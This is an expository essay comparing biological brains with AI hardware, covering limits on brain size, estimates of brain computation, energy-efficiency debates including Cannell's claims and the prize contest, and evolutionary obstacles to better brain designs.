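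At 120 m/s, a brain could fill 0.11 cubic metres, the volume of about 80 human brains, and still meet the 10-millisecond limit. But few axons in the brain carry signals nearly that fast. If all its long connections were 1 µm wide, a brain would have to be smaller than a walnut to meet the limit. Human brains are far larger, so they evidently work well enough with longer delays for most of their signals. Thinking also doesn't require every part of a brain to exchange signals with every other part that quickly. Delay makes a larger brain slower to coordinate, but it doesn't set a definite maximum size.

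### Hofman's limit

Hofman does give a maximum, which he gets by extending the growth of grey and white matter to brains larger than ours. He assumes that both would keep growing at the same rates as in existing primates. Whatever volume is left over has to hold the cerebellum, the brainstem and everything else outside the cortex:

$$V_{\text{rest}}=V-aV^{0.985}-bV^{1.241}$$

With volumes in cubic centimetres, $a\approx0.503$ and $b\approx0.063$ reproduce the sizes he reports, and give the following:

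| Brain volume (cm³) | Cortical grey matter (cm³) | White matter (cm³) | Everything else (cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (about human) | 632 | 505 | 263 |
| 2,800 | 1,251 | 1,195 | 354 |
| 3,575 | 1,591 | 1,618 | 366 |
| 5,000 | 2,214 | 2,453 | 333 |
| 8,750 | 3,843 | 4,913 | about 0 |

At first the rest of the brain grows along with the cortex. But white matter takes up a growing share of each added cubic centimetre, and at 3,575 cm³ the cortex takes up all of the added volume. Beyond that size the other structures would have to shrink, and at about 8,750 cm³ only cortex would be left. Hofman concludes that the brain reaches its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cm³, two to three times its present size, and becomes less efficient beyond that. He also describes an older model by Prothero and Sundsten, which puts the maximum at 2,800 cm³. In that model, as the cortex folds more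 tightly, the openings through which fibres enter and leave the folds eventually begin to shrink.

The calculation is sound, but it doesn't establish much about intelligence. It gives the brain size at which the volume outside the cortex peaks, and Hofman infers that processing capacity peaks at the same size. But a brain might work well with more cortex and a slightly smaller brainstem. The peak is also far outside the data, which stop at the human brain, and is sensitive to the exponents. Lowering the white-matter exponent by 0.02, the margin Hofman gives for it, moves the peak to about 4,200 cm³ if the human values stay fixed.

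Hofman's claim that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence is also odd, because his own model leaves room for a brain two and a half times as large. He may mean that growing to that size would bring only small gains, but the model does not measure them.

### Cochrane's estimate

Cochrane and colleagues modelled performance more directly. They define intelligence as the number of memories a brain can compare with its present situation in a given time, which makes response time very important. If each memory element connects to $I$ others, a signal can reach all $M$ elements in about $\log M/\log I$ steps. More connections mean fewer steps, but they also take up space, so signals have further to travel. For $M=10^{15}$, with 2 milliseconds per synapse and axons that conduct at 10 m/s, they compared a sparsely connected brain, a normal one and a fully connected one:

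| Connections per element | Steps | Brain width | Time at synapses | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

The normal brain performs much better than either extreme. The widths are only rough, since their rule that volume grows with the number of connections would give 0.6 cm and about 460 m for the two extremes, but the ranking stays the same. When they varied both the number of connections and the speed of the axons, they found that a brain of about twice the present volume performed best, with human performance 20–30% lower. Performance changes little near that best size.

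In their conclusions, however, they put the human brain within 10–20% of its "absolute maximum" and don't explain why the gap is smaller. More importantly, the result depends on their definition of intelligence. A brain that took half a second longer to answer but could hold a longer argument in mind would do badly in this model, even if it were much better at mathematics.

Both estimates are based on the brain's present design. Cochrane and colleagues take pulse width and synapse time from existing neurons, and argue that genetic engineering could not produce a tenfold improvement without changing several such properties at once. Hofman assumes that larger brains would keep primate proportions, though he admits that new structures or more specialised areas might evolve. Both therefore estimate a ceiling for enlarged human brains, and the ceiling for brains made of neurons in general could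 be higher.

### Are humans near the limit?

Other mammals already have brains larger than Hofman's peak. According to Bostrom, a sperm whale's brain is five times the size of ours, and Scientific American's comparison with a honeybee implies that an elephant's weighs about 5 kilograms. So mammals can grow, feed and cool brains several times the size of a human one, at least in very large bodies. These animals are not obviously more intelligent than people. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that neurons in the brains of elephants and whales are much less densely packed, so signals have farther to travel between them and communication is slower.

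Brain volume is a poor guide to the number of neurons. When brain mass doubles from one primate species to another, the number of neurons roughly doubles too, but in rodents it rises by only about 60%. A rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh about 45 kilograms. Humans benefit from the primate pattern, but some birds pack neurons more densely. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) examined the brains of 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Large-brained parrots and members of the crow family had at least as many forebrain neurons as some primates with much larger brains.

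*Bird brains*, a commentary on bird cognition, suggests that birds evolved these small, densely packed neurons because they had to stay light enough to fly. At that density, a human-sized brain would hold roughly 170 billion neurons. Nobody knows whether a brain that large could be so densely packed, and at 6 kilocalories per billion neurons it would use about twice as much energy as a human brain. Still, bird brains show that evolution can produce more tightly packed neurons than those of primates, and a model that assumes primate proportions doesn't account for such brains.

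People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), the largest meta-analysis, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores. Different ways of choosing and analysing the studies gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, and selective publication had probably inflated the result somewhat. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports 0.276 for a single sample of 18,426 people, which avoids the problem of combining unlike studies. A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 3 or 4 IQ points higher.

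Part of this relationship is probably causal. Among siblings raised together, the one with the larger brain tends to score slightly higher on cognitive tests. *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure* used genetic variants linked to brain volume as a natural experiment and found evidence that greater volume raises cognitive ability, although the estimates from individual variants were quite inconsistent. Other factors clearly matter too, since men's brains are larger than women's on average but their mean intelligence differs very little, if at all.

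The small positive correlation between brain size and intelligence suggests that more tissue still helps, at least within the range of healthy human brains. It doesn't show what would happen at twice the size. Cochrane and colleagues note that Neanderthal braincases were up to 20% larger than ours, so a somewhat larger human brain was possible, whether or not it was more capable.

This evidence fits a trade-off much better than a hard limit. For ancestors who had to find every calorie, more neurons meant more hours of feeding, a greater burden on the mother and a longer childhood. Natural selection would stop favouring larger brains once these disadvantages outweighed the benefit to survival and reproduction, even if more neurons would still have improved thinking. Human brain size may therefore be a local optimum for leaving descendants but not for intelligence. It is still unclear how much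 of the trade-off came from diet and how much from slow development.

Wiring and delay also make each addition less useful than the one before. Laughlin's work on noisy axons points to a fairly firm minimum axon width, but he told Scientific American that he doubts the brain as a whole has a comparable hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead. Cheap food has removed much of the energy problem for many people, but a brain twice the size with the same layout would still need about 2.4 times as much white matter.

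## How large is the hardware advantage once energy is counted?

A computer can be far larger than any skull, provided someone pays for its electricity. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, based a case for superhuman AI on this in the podcast episode Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He compared a brain with a data centre on four measures:

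| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 W | 200 MW | 10<sup>7</sup> |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about 10<sup>6</sup> |
| Signalling frequency | 100–200 Hz | 10 billion Hz | 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> |
| Signal speed | 30 m/s | 300,000 km/s | 10<sup>7</sup> |

Legg puts the data centre six to eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) ahead on all four measures at once, and his arithmetic is right. He concludes that AI will go far beyond human intelligence, but accepts that some tasks may be too computationally complex for a superintelligence to do much better than people.

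### Which ratios compare like with like?

Power and weight measure the resources a system uses, not how much thinking it does. A data centre also serves many users at once. If one drawing 200 MW held a million conversations at the same time, each would use an average of 200 watts, only ten times what a brain uses.

Signal speed is a fairer comparison. Light travels about ten million times faster than a signal at 30 m/s, and most of the brain's axons are slower than that. But a data centre is also much bigger than a brain. A signal at 30 m/s crosses 10 cm of brain in 3.3 milliseconds, while light crosses a 300-metre building in a thousandth of a millisecond, so the data centre's parts can exchange signals about 3,300 times faster than the brain's. In real cables, where signals travel at about 0.7 of light speed, the advantage is about 2,300 times.

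The frequencies are the hardest to compare. A neuron combines the inputs of thousands of synapses before it fires, whereas each circuit in a chip completes only one small step per clock tick. Processors in data centres run at a few billion hertz at most, so Legg's figure of 10 billion hertz fits the links between chips better than the chips. A processor may also wait hundreds of ticks for a number to arrive from memory. A synapse avoids this delay because it stores the strength of a connection where it is used.

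Multiplying the four ratios would give about 10<sup>28</sup>, which doesn't measure anything.

### How much computing would match a brain?

A better comparison needs a measure that applies to both systems. The usual choice is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a computer does each second. Neurons don't do such operations, so Carlsmith (2020) asked in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task a brain can.

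In a summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he compares this to planning a brick bridge by studying an old steel one. You can work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, but not the fewest you would need to span the river. His figures likewise estimate what is sufficient, and the minimum could be much lower.

He relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to imitate the signals between cells. With 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> spikes reach synapses every second. Simple models need about 1 FLOP for each of these events, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case synapses are more complicated. That gives

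$$10^{13}\times 1\ \text{ to }\ 10^{15}\times 100 \;=\; 10^{13}\ \text{ to }\ 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

The same range would cover the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, at between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of the 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. Carlsmith thinks the range probably covers learning too, and that slower chemical signals add little. Applying one very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron to every neuron would raise the total to about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

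The functional method estimates how much computation a computer needs to do roughly the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes a billion calculations a second, which scales to between 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the firing of real retinal cells need much more computation, and scale to between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup>. Carlsmith also used an image classifier as a stand-in for a small part of the visual cortex. This gave 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, but he describes two of the inputs as "very made-up".

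A third approach uses the physics of heat to calculate the most computing that 20 watts could power, which is about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s if each operation erases a single bit. The last method is based on how much information the brain moves around. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats each spike arriving at a synapse as one step along a link in a network and estimates 0.18 to 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> steps a second. Supercomputers perform about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second, so by this method a machine comparable to the brain would perform very roughly 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

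Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed below 10%. The methods share many assumptions about which details of neurons matter, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, a hundredfold error would matter much less here than in most engineering, because the machines are so large.

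### One chip and one brain

An accelerator is a chip designed to do the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, does about 2.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, has about 180 gigabytes of fast memory and draws up to 1,000 watts.

In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell estimates the brain's memory at about 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 125 terabytes. He assumes about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses that each store about 5 bits.

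| | Brain | B200 accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | 10<sup>15</sup> probably enough to match it (10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>) | 2.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Memory | about 125 TB | 0.18 TB |
| Power | 20 W | 1,000 W |
| FLOP per joule | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> (5 × 10<sup>11</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>) | 2.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

One such chip may therefore do enough arithmetic to match a brain, but holding a network with as much memory would take about 700. Cannell similarly calculated that about a thousand graphics chips from 2021 could hold a brain-sized network and run about a thousand copies of it at the speed of a brain. The copies share the stored connections, so the chips can fetch each connection from memory once and use it for every copy. Each copy would need about 1 kilowatt, or 50 times what a brain uses.

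In the last row of the table, the brain is about 20 times as efficient as the chip. But the brain's figure depends on Carlsmith's estimate, and across his main range the result runs from the chip being four times as efficient to the brain being 2,000 times as efficient. The comparison also assumes software that turns FLOP into thinking as well as the brain's circuits do.

### The Landauer limit

To erase a bit, a device has to end up in the same state whether the bit was 0 or 1, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the total number of possible states fall, so the device's surroundings have to make up for the loss by taking in heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it is

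$$E=kT\ln 2=(1.38\times10^{-23})(310)(0.693)\approx 3\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

At the Landauer limit, 20 watts would be enough for nearly 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bit erasures a second. If about 10<sup>14</sup> spikes reach synapses each second, the brain spends 2 × 10<sup>-13</sup> joules on each of them, nearly 70 million times the Landauer limit. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* quotes Cannell's attack on this claim.

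The ratio of the two numbers means little, however, unless each spike corresponds to about one erased bit. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that using Landauer's principle to set an upper limit on the brain's computing is a bit like using the world's population to set an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. He still found the limit useful for answering the view that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

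The limit also applies only to erasing bits, which every commercial processor does constantly. In theory, a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could use far less energy. The physicist David Wolpert is doubtful, and reports in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* that physicists who work on such questions now regard reversible computing as a non-starter.

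### Is the brain close to a practical limit?

Cannell argues that any device that has to work quickly and reliably needs far more energy than the Landauer limit. Thermal motion flips a switch with a probability of roughly $e^{-E/kT}$, where $E$ is the energy that holds the switch in place. At 70 millivolts, about the voltage a neuron uses, a switch holding a single electron would be wrong about 6% of the time. Synapses, like groups of ion channels, reduce this error by averaging over many unreliable carriers.

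Cannell estimates that a synapse with the equivalent of 8-bit precision needs about 100,000 charge carriers, each with about 0.1 electronvolts of energy. That makes 1.6 × 10<sup>-15</sup> joules per event, or 0.16 watts for the whole brain at 10<sup>14</sup> events a second and 1.6 watts at 10<sup>15</sup>. The estimate depends heavily on the 8-bit assumption, because the number of carriers roughly quadruples with each extra bit. He cites measurements of about 5 bits for average synapses, and argues that the few large and precise ones use most of the energy.

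Cannell then adds the wiring. He treats a wire or an axon as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, and assumes that moving a bit takes one switching energy per tile. With 1 electronvolt per tile for reliable signals, moving a bit 1 millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules (10<sup>-13</sup> joules). Weaker signals with elaborate error correction could reduce this to about 10. At 100 femtojoules, a million kilometres of axons and dendrites carrying 10 bits a second would use about 1 watt. On these figures, a brain that runs on 10 watts, the number Cannell prefers, is within about a factor of ten of the best that a conventional computer of its size could do.

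The wiring estimate drew the strongest criticism. In 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had found Cannell's case persuasive, posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, which received more than a hundred comments. The physicist Steven Byrnes objected to modelling a short wire as a row of tiles. When the voltage at one end of a wire 0.1 millimetres long rises over 0.1 nanoseconds, the voltage along the rest of the wire rises with it. Because the parts of the wire don't copy bits from one another, Landauer's principle doesn't require each part to give off heat.

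Another winning entry tested the claimed minimum on a real product, a thick coaxial cable 100 metres long. A 1-watt signal at 5 GHz loses about 0.9 watts to heat on the way, but could in theory carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is then

$$\frac{0.9\ \text{W}}{1.6\times10^{11}\ \text{bits/s}\times10^{5}\ \text{mm}}\approx 6\times10^{-17}\ \text{joules per bit per mm}$$

or 0.06 femtojoules, well over a hundred times below Cannell's lowest figure. Nobody could fit such a cable inside a chip, whose narrow wires really do lose 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. But if this were a law of physics, a thick cable would have to obey it too. Wires do use much of the energy in today's chips, and Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* counts them alongside transistors when it estimates how efficient conventional chips could become. The amount they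 use, though, depends on engineering.

Oldenziel judged the entries on whether they added new technical arguments, not on who was right. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he gave four people $150 each and wrote that he had become much more sceptical of Cannell's case and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found Cannell's account of the trade-offs between speed, memory and energy sensible. The contest did not settle how close the brain is to a practical limit, but it seriously weakened one of the two calculations that put the brain near that limit.

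Experts Carlsmith consulted also disagree. Wolpert presumes that natural selection has made the brain highly efficient, given how much of the body's energy it uses. Jess Riedel, another physicist, thinks the brain is very unlikely to compute anywhere near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, he points out that biological systems sometimes use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits.

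Even if Cannell is right about the brain's energy efficiency, a much less efficient machine could still be cheap to power. One comment on *Brain Efficiency* compares brains to birds, which fly very efficiently per calorie. A plane uses far more energy, but jet fuel is cheap and the plane gets from New York to London much sooner. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour. Cannell accepts much of this, and says that human labour costs tens of thousands of times more than the equivalent raw energy.

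His claim would still matter for how capable machines can become. If brains are near the practical limit of efficiency, engineers can't expect to make conventional computers thousands of times more efficient than a brain, and further gains in capacity have to come mostly from using more power. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes doubts that the dispute over wires bears directly on the risk from AI. That seems right for the first machines to match humans, because their builders would gladly pay for the electricity.

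### Could energy use rule out superintelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence built from present-day semiconductors would be orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than human brains, and that it would have to surpass a large population of people rather than one person. Multiplying the efficiency gap by the size of that population gives an energy requirement that they think no such system could meet.

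If a machine needs $r$ times as much power as a brain for the same thinking, and has to do the thinking of $N$ people, its power is

$$P=20\,rN\ \text{watts}$$

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with a capacity of about 946 MW. Here is how many brains' worth of thinking that would support at different levels of inefficiency:

| Power for one brain's worth | Compared with a brain | Brains' worth from 946 MW |
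|---|---|---|
| 20 W | equal | 47 million |
| 1 kW (Cannell's estimate) | 50 times | about 950,000 |
| 20 kW | 1,000 times | 47,000 |
| 20 MW | 1,000,000 times | 47 |

The argument succeeds if a superintelligence has to equal everyone alive. At 20 kilowatts per brain, matching 8.2 billion brains would take 164 terawatts, nearly fifty times the world's average electricity generation. Even at Cannell's figure of 1 kilowatt, it would take more than twice what the world generates.

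But a superintelligence doesn't have to surpass a whole population. A machine that reasoned much better than any single person would show that human intelligence is not the ceiling, and it would fit within one existing data centre even if it were a million times less efficient than a brain. The requirement to surpass a population makes more sense for a machine that has to out-think all scientists combined or run an economy. Even then, the machine would not have to reproduce everyone's everyday thoughts, and most people aren't working on the same problem.

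A mind can also be more intelligent without doing more thinking of the same kind. Another comment on Cannell's essay notes that the mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than most people, though his brain used about the same power. Cannell replies that this example doesn't show that a brain can be orders of magnitude more productive. That is probably right, but the example does mean that we can't infer a mind's ability from how much power it uses.

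Training a machine takes energy too. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Colossus 2 at full power uses that much in 13 seconds, and training a large model takes weeks or months. But a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as the hardware allows, while each child has to learn separately.

Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion is about present-day chips. It would not establish a limit on what physics allows, because the brain already does human-level thinking on 20 watts.

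### Total capacity

A data centre the size of Colossus 2, filled only with B200s, would hold about 470,000 of them if each used 2 kilowatts, including cooling, networking and other equipment. Together they would do about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. That is a million times Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, and he thought matching a brain was unlikely to require more.

This advantage is large, but well short of the factor of 47 million you get by dividing the data centre's power by a brain's. Whether engineers can use this much arithmetic to build one better thinker, and not just many average ones, depends on software.

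### Speed of thought

A B200 runs at about two billion clock cycles a second, but it can read only about 8 terabytes a second from its main memory. That memory holds 180 gigabytes, so the chip can read all of it about 44 times a second. A language model that filled the memory and used every weight for each word could therefore write at most 44 words a second for any one user. Developers raise this limit by spreading a model over many chips and designing it to use only some of its weights at a time. Commercial models commonly write 50 to 200 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while people speak two or three words a second. The models therefore produce language perhaps 15 to 60 times faster than people speak.

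Counting sequential steps gives a similar answer. Cannell allows about 10 milliseconds for each step in the brain, or a hundred steps a second. A model with 100 layers that writes 100 tokens a second goes through 10,000 sequential layers a second. If a layer is comparable to a step, the model is about a hundred times faster, and could do a year of uninterrupted reasoning in under four days, provided the reasoning was as good.

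Cannell doubts that engineers could speed up a brain-sized network much further. He estimates that an artificial brain running a thousand times faster than ours would use about 10 kilowatts, and one running a million times faster about 10 megawatts, in the same volume. He calculates that the surface of the faster one would be hotter than the sun's. But that assumes the machine cools by radiating heat, which accounts for little of the cooling in brains or chips. One commenter calculated that water flowing through pipes with a total cross-section of 100 square centimetres could carry away 400 megawatts. Spreading the parts out or pumping coolant between them would make heat less of an obstacle, though it would not reduce the power the machine needs.

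Machines have a much greater advantage in tasks that need long chains of simple steps. A brain that recognises an object in a fraction of a second has time for only a few dozen steps in a row, so brains could never have evolved a way of seeing that needed a thousand. A processor can do a thousand steps in about a microsecond. Some good ways of thinking may therefore be practical for machines but far too slow for brains, although nobody knows how many there are or how much they would help.

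### Work per joule

Brains compare best with chips on energy use. Carlsmith's central estimate is very uncertain, but it implies that a brain is about 20 times as energy-efficient as a B200. The chip would do even worse if it had to fetch a brain-sized set of connections to run only one mind.

Chips are becoming more energy-efficient, though not very quickly. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 did about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers, and the B200 does about five times as many, so efficiency doubled roughly every three years. At that rate, closing a 20-fold gap would take about 13 years, and conventional chips could reach their limits before then. Lower-precision arithmetic helps, and so would designs that store each weight where they use it, as a synapse does. Cannell expects future AI hardware to become more like a brain for this reason.

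## Which brain designs could evolution not reach?

A neuron that uses slightly less energy benefits an animal immediately, so selection could make brains more energy-efficient in small steps. The layout of a brain is harder to change. Selection keeps a new layout only if the animals that have it survive and breed about as well as their neighbours, and the same is true of every intermediate layout.

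### Peaks and valleys

Take an organism with two genes, each of which has an old and a new version. The numbers show how many offspring each combination leaves, relative to the original:

| | Old second gene | New second gene |
|---|---|---|
| Old first gene | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| New first gene | 0.98 | 1.10 |

If two new genes together give an organism 10% more offspring, but either one alone gives it 2% fewer, selection tends to remove the first change before the second arrives. Biologists picture this as a landscape in which height stands for reproductive success, an image the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. The original organism sits at a local optimum, separated from the higher peak by a valley.

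Populations do sometimes cross valleys. One way is drift, the random rise and fall of gene versions because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. In a population of $N$ organisms with one copy of each gene, a new mutation that changes reproductive success by $s$ spreads to everyone with a probability of roughly

$$P=\frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

For $s=-0.02$ and a population of 100, the probability of fixation is about 0.0008, compared with 0.01 for a mutation with no effect. With 1,000 organisms, it drops to about 2 × 10<sup>-19</sup>. Drift can therefore carry a population across a fitness valley only when the population is small or the valley is shallow.

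Large populations can cross the valley another way, because they always contain a few carriers of each harmful mutation, and one carrier may acquire the second mutation before its line dies out. If each mutation occurs once in 100 million births, a population of a billion organisms would cross this valley about once every half a million generations. That would take about 19 years for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes. A population of ten thousand large animals would need over 50 billion generations.

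Gene duplication can remove the valley, because one copy keeps doing the old job while the other changes. Our red-green colour vision began this way, when an ancestral primate acquired a second copy of the gene for a light-sensitive pigment and the two copies came to produce pigments sensitive to different colours. A new environment can also remove the valley. If the first new gene alone gives a fitness of 1.03 in a colder climate, the lineage can reach the peak one step at a time and keep its gains when the climate warms again.

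A landscape with two genes also exaggerates the problem. Real genomes can change in a huge number of directions, and a design that can't improve in two of them may still improve in a third. A design that needs ten changes at once, and gets no benefit from any nine of them, is much harder for evolution to reach.

Development makes some large changes easier than this suggests. Researchers have grown tadpoles with eyes on their tails, and the optic nerves of these eyes connect to the spinal cord rather than the brain. The tadpoles could still learn from what the eyes detected, as Pezzulo and Levin (2026) point out in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, and the layout needed no new mutation or selection to work. A nervous system that adjusts to its body can keep a lineage alive through changes that would break a more rigid machine.

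### Tinkering, and how good the usual examples are

In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the biologist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes things from whatever is available. An engineer, by contrast, works to a plan, with materials and tools chosen for it, and can discard the old model. Fish and reptiles have counterparts of the main divisions of our brains, so mammals enlarged and rewired parts that their ancestors already had. This is still tinkering, but the old and new parts are less distinct than Jacob suggested when he likened the neocortex, which sits on top of older structures and only partly controls them, to a jet engine on an old horse cart.

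Biologists often cite the human retina as an example of poor design. Light has to cross several layers of nerve cells to reach the photoreceptors, which face away from the light. The nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot. In an octopus, the photoreceptors sit in front of the nerve fibres, so there is no blind spot.

The human layout has advantages, though. Its photoreceptors sit against a layer of cells that recycles their pigment and digests their worn-out tips, with a rich blood supply just behind. In *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina*, Franze and colleagues (2007) found that long support cells in guinea pig retinas guide light through the layers in front of the photoreceptors. Labin and colleagues (2014) found that these cells also send more of the red and green light to the cones, which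 handle colour, while more of the blue leaks out to the rods. An engineer might keep all this and remove the blind spot, but the gain would be small because each eye covers the other's blind spot.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a much better example. It runs from the brain to the voice box by way of the chest, where its left branch loops under the aorta. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a direct route past the arteries of the gills. As necks lengthened and the heart moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. A giraffe's nerve is more than 4 metres long, although the direct distance is well under half a metre. At 50 m/s, the detour adds about 80 milliseconds. The direct route works well. In fewer than one person in a hundred, an unusual artery leaves the right-hand nerve free to go straight to the voice box, and most of these people never notice. Evolution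 missed the shortcut because the nerve and artery develop together in the embryo, and freeing the nerve usually means disturbing a major blood vessel.

It is harder to tell whether a valley kept animals from evolving large wheels. No animal has them, although many bacteria swim with a filament that a tiny rotary motor spins. A large living wheel would need blood and nerves, which can't cross a joint that keeps turning, and a joint that turned only part of the way would not yet be a wheel. These obstacles suggest a valley, but wheels are also bad at climbing over rocks and roots. Where there are no roads, an animal with wheels might be worse off than one without them.

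Radio is a stronger case because a radio link would be useful to many animals, yet no known animal has one. Some electric fish signal with up to about 2,000 pulses a second. A radio wave of that frequency is 150 km long, and a fish-sized aerial would radiate almost no power at that wavelength. An animal would need frequencies at least tens of thousands of times higher for practical radio, and protein channels can't produce them. The first animal with a receiver would also have no signals from other animals to receive. Animals did evolve signals that use light, because many of their neighbours already had eyes.

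### Ten bits a second

Nobody knows the best layout for a brain, so nobody can point to a detour in its wiring as plain as the laryngeal nerve's. Jost (2021), in *Biology, geometry and information*, describes brain wiring as a compromise between the speeds of many different signals. He asks whether a radically different or more systematic design might do better, and leaves the question open.

One candidate for an inherited flaw is that people can think deliberately about only one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, came to this by measuring how much information people act on. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An expert typist copies two words a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

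$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}}\times5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}}\times1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}}=10\ \text{bits/s}$$

Typists do rely on the predictability, since their speed drops sharply when they have to copy random letters. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures from laboratory studies and competitions:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for 5 minutes | 4.9 |
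| Top-level Tetris | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking | 39 |

Slow fingers do not explain the low numbers. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, and the record holder took in his cube's arrangement in 5.5 seconds, a task that hardly requires fast movement. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that perception and movement seem to run at matching rates.

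The senses take in far more. A cone, one of the eye's colour receptors, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of this rate to 10 bits a second at about 100 million, which they say may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

Much of that ratio, however, arises before signals reach the visual cortex. *The restless brain* cites older estimates that only a million bits a second leave the retina and 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex, which is a thousand times the final 10 bits. These estimates are very rough, and Zheng and Meister allow up to 100 million bits a second for the optic nerve. Whichever figure is right, the ratio compares what the eye could transmit with what a person uses for one task.

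A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to explain why thinking is serial either. A realistic model of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and a fruit fly uses fewer than 200,000 to fly, court and fight. The human prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be less of a puzzle if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel.

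Zheng and Meister suggest that what the first brains did may explain why people follow only one line of thought at a time. Only animals that move have nervous systems, and a simple early one probably steered the animal towards food and away from predators. An animal is in one place and can make only one movement at a time, so it had little need to work out several routes at once. On this account, abstract thought reuses the machinery for steering and inherited this limit. They note that parts of the cerebellum, long known for controlling movement, are also used in thinking, and that memory champions memorise lists of digits by imagining a walk and leaving items along the way.

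This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The imagined walks show that people remember places well, but they don't show that steering made thought serial, and Zheng and Meister say that the suggestion doesn't explain how the brain's circuits impose the limit. Parallel planning might also have helped an animal with one body. A chess player moves one piece at a time but would gain a lot from examining a hundred lines of play at once, and Zheng and Meister point out that even grandmasters examine them one by one. Perhaps no series of small improvements led to a parallel planner, or perhaps our ancestors' world was slow enough that one plan at a time was sufficient.

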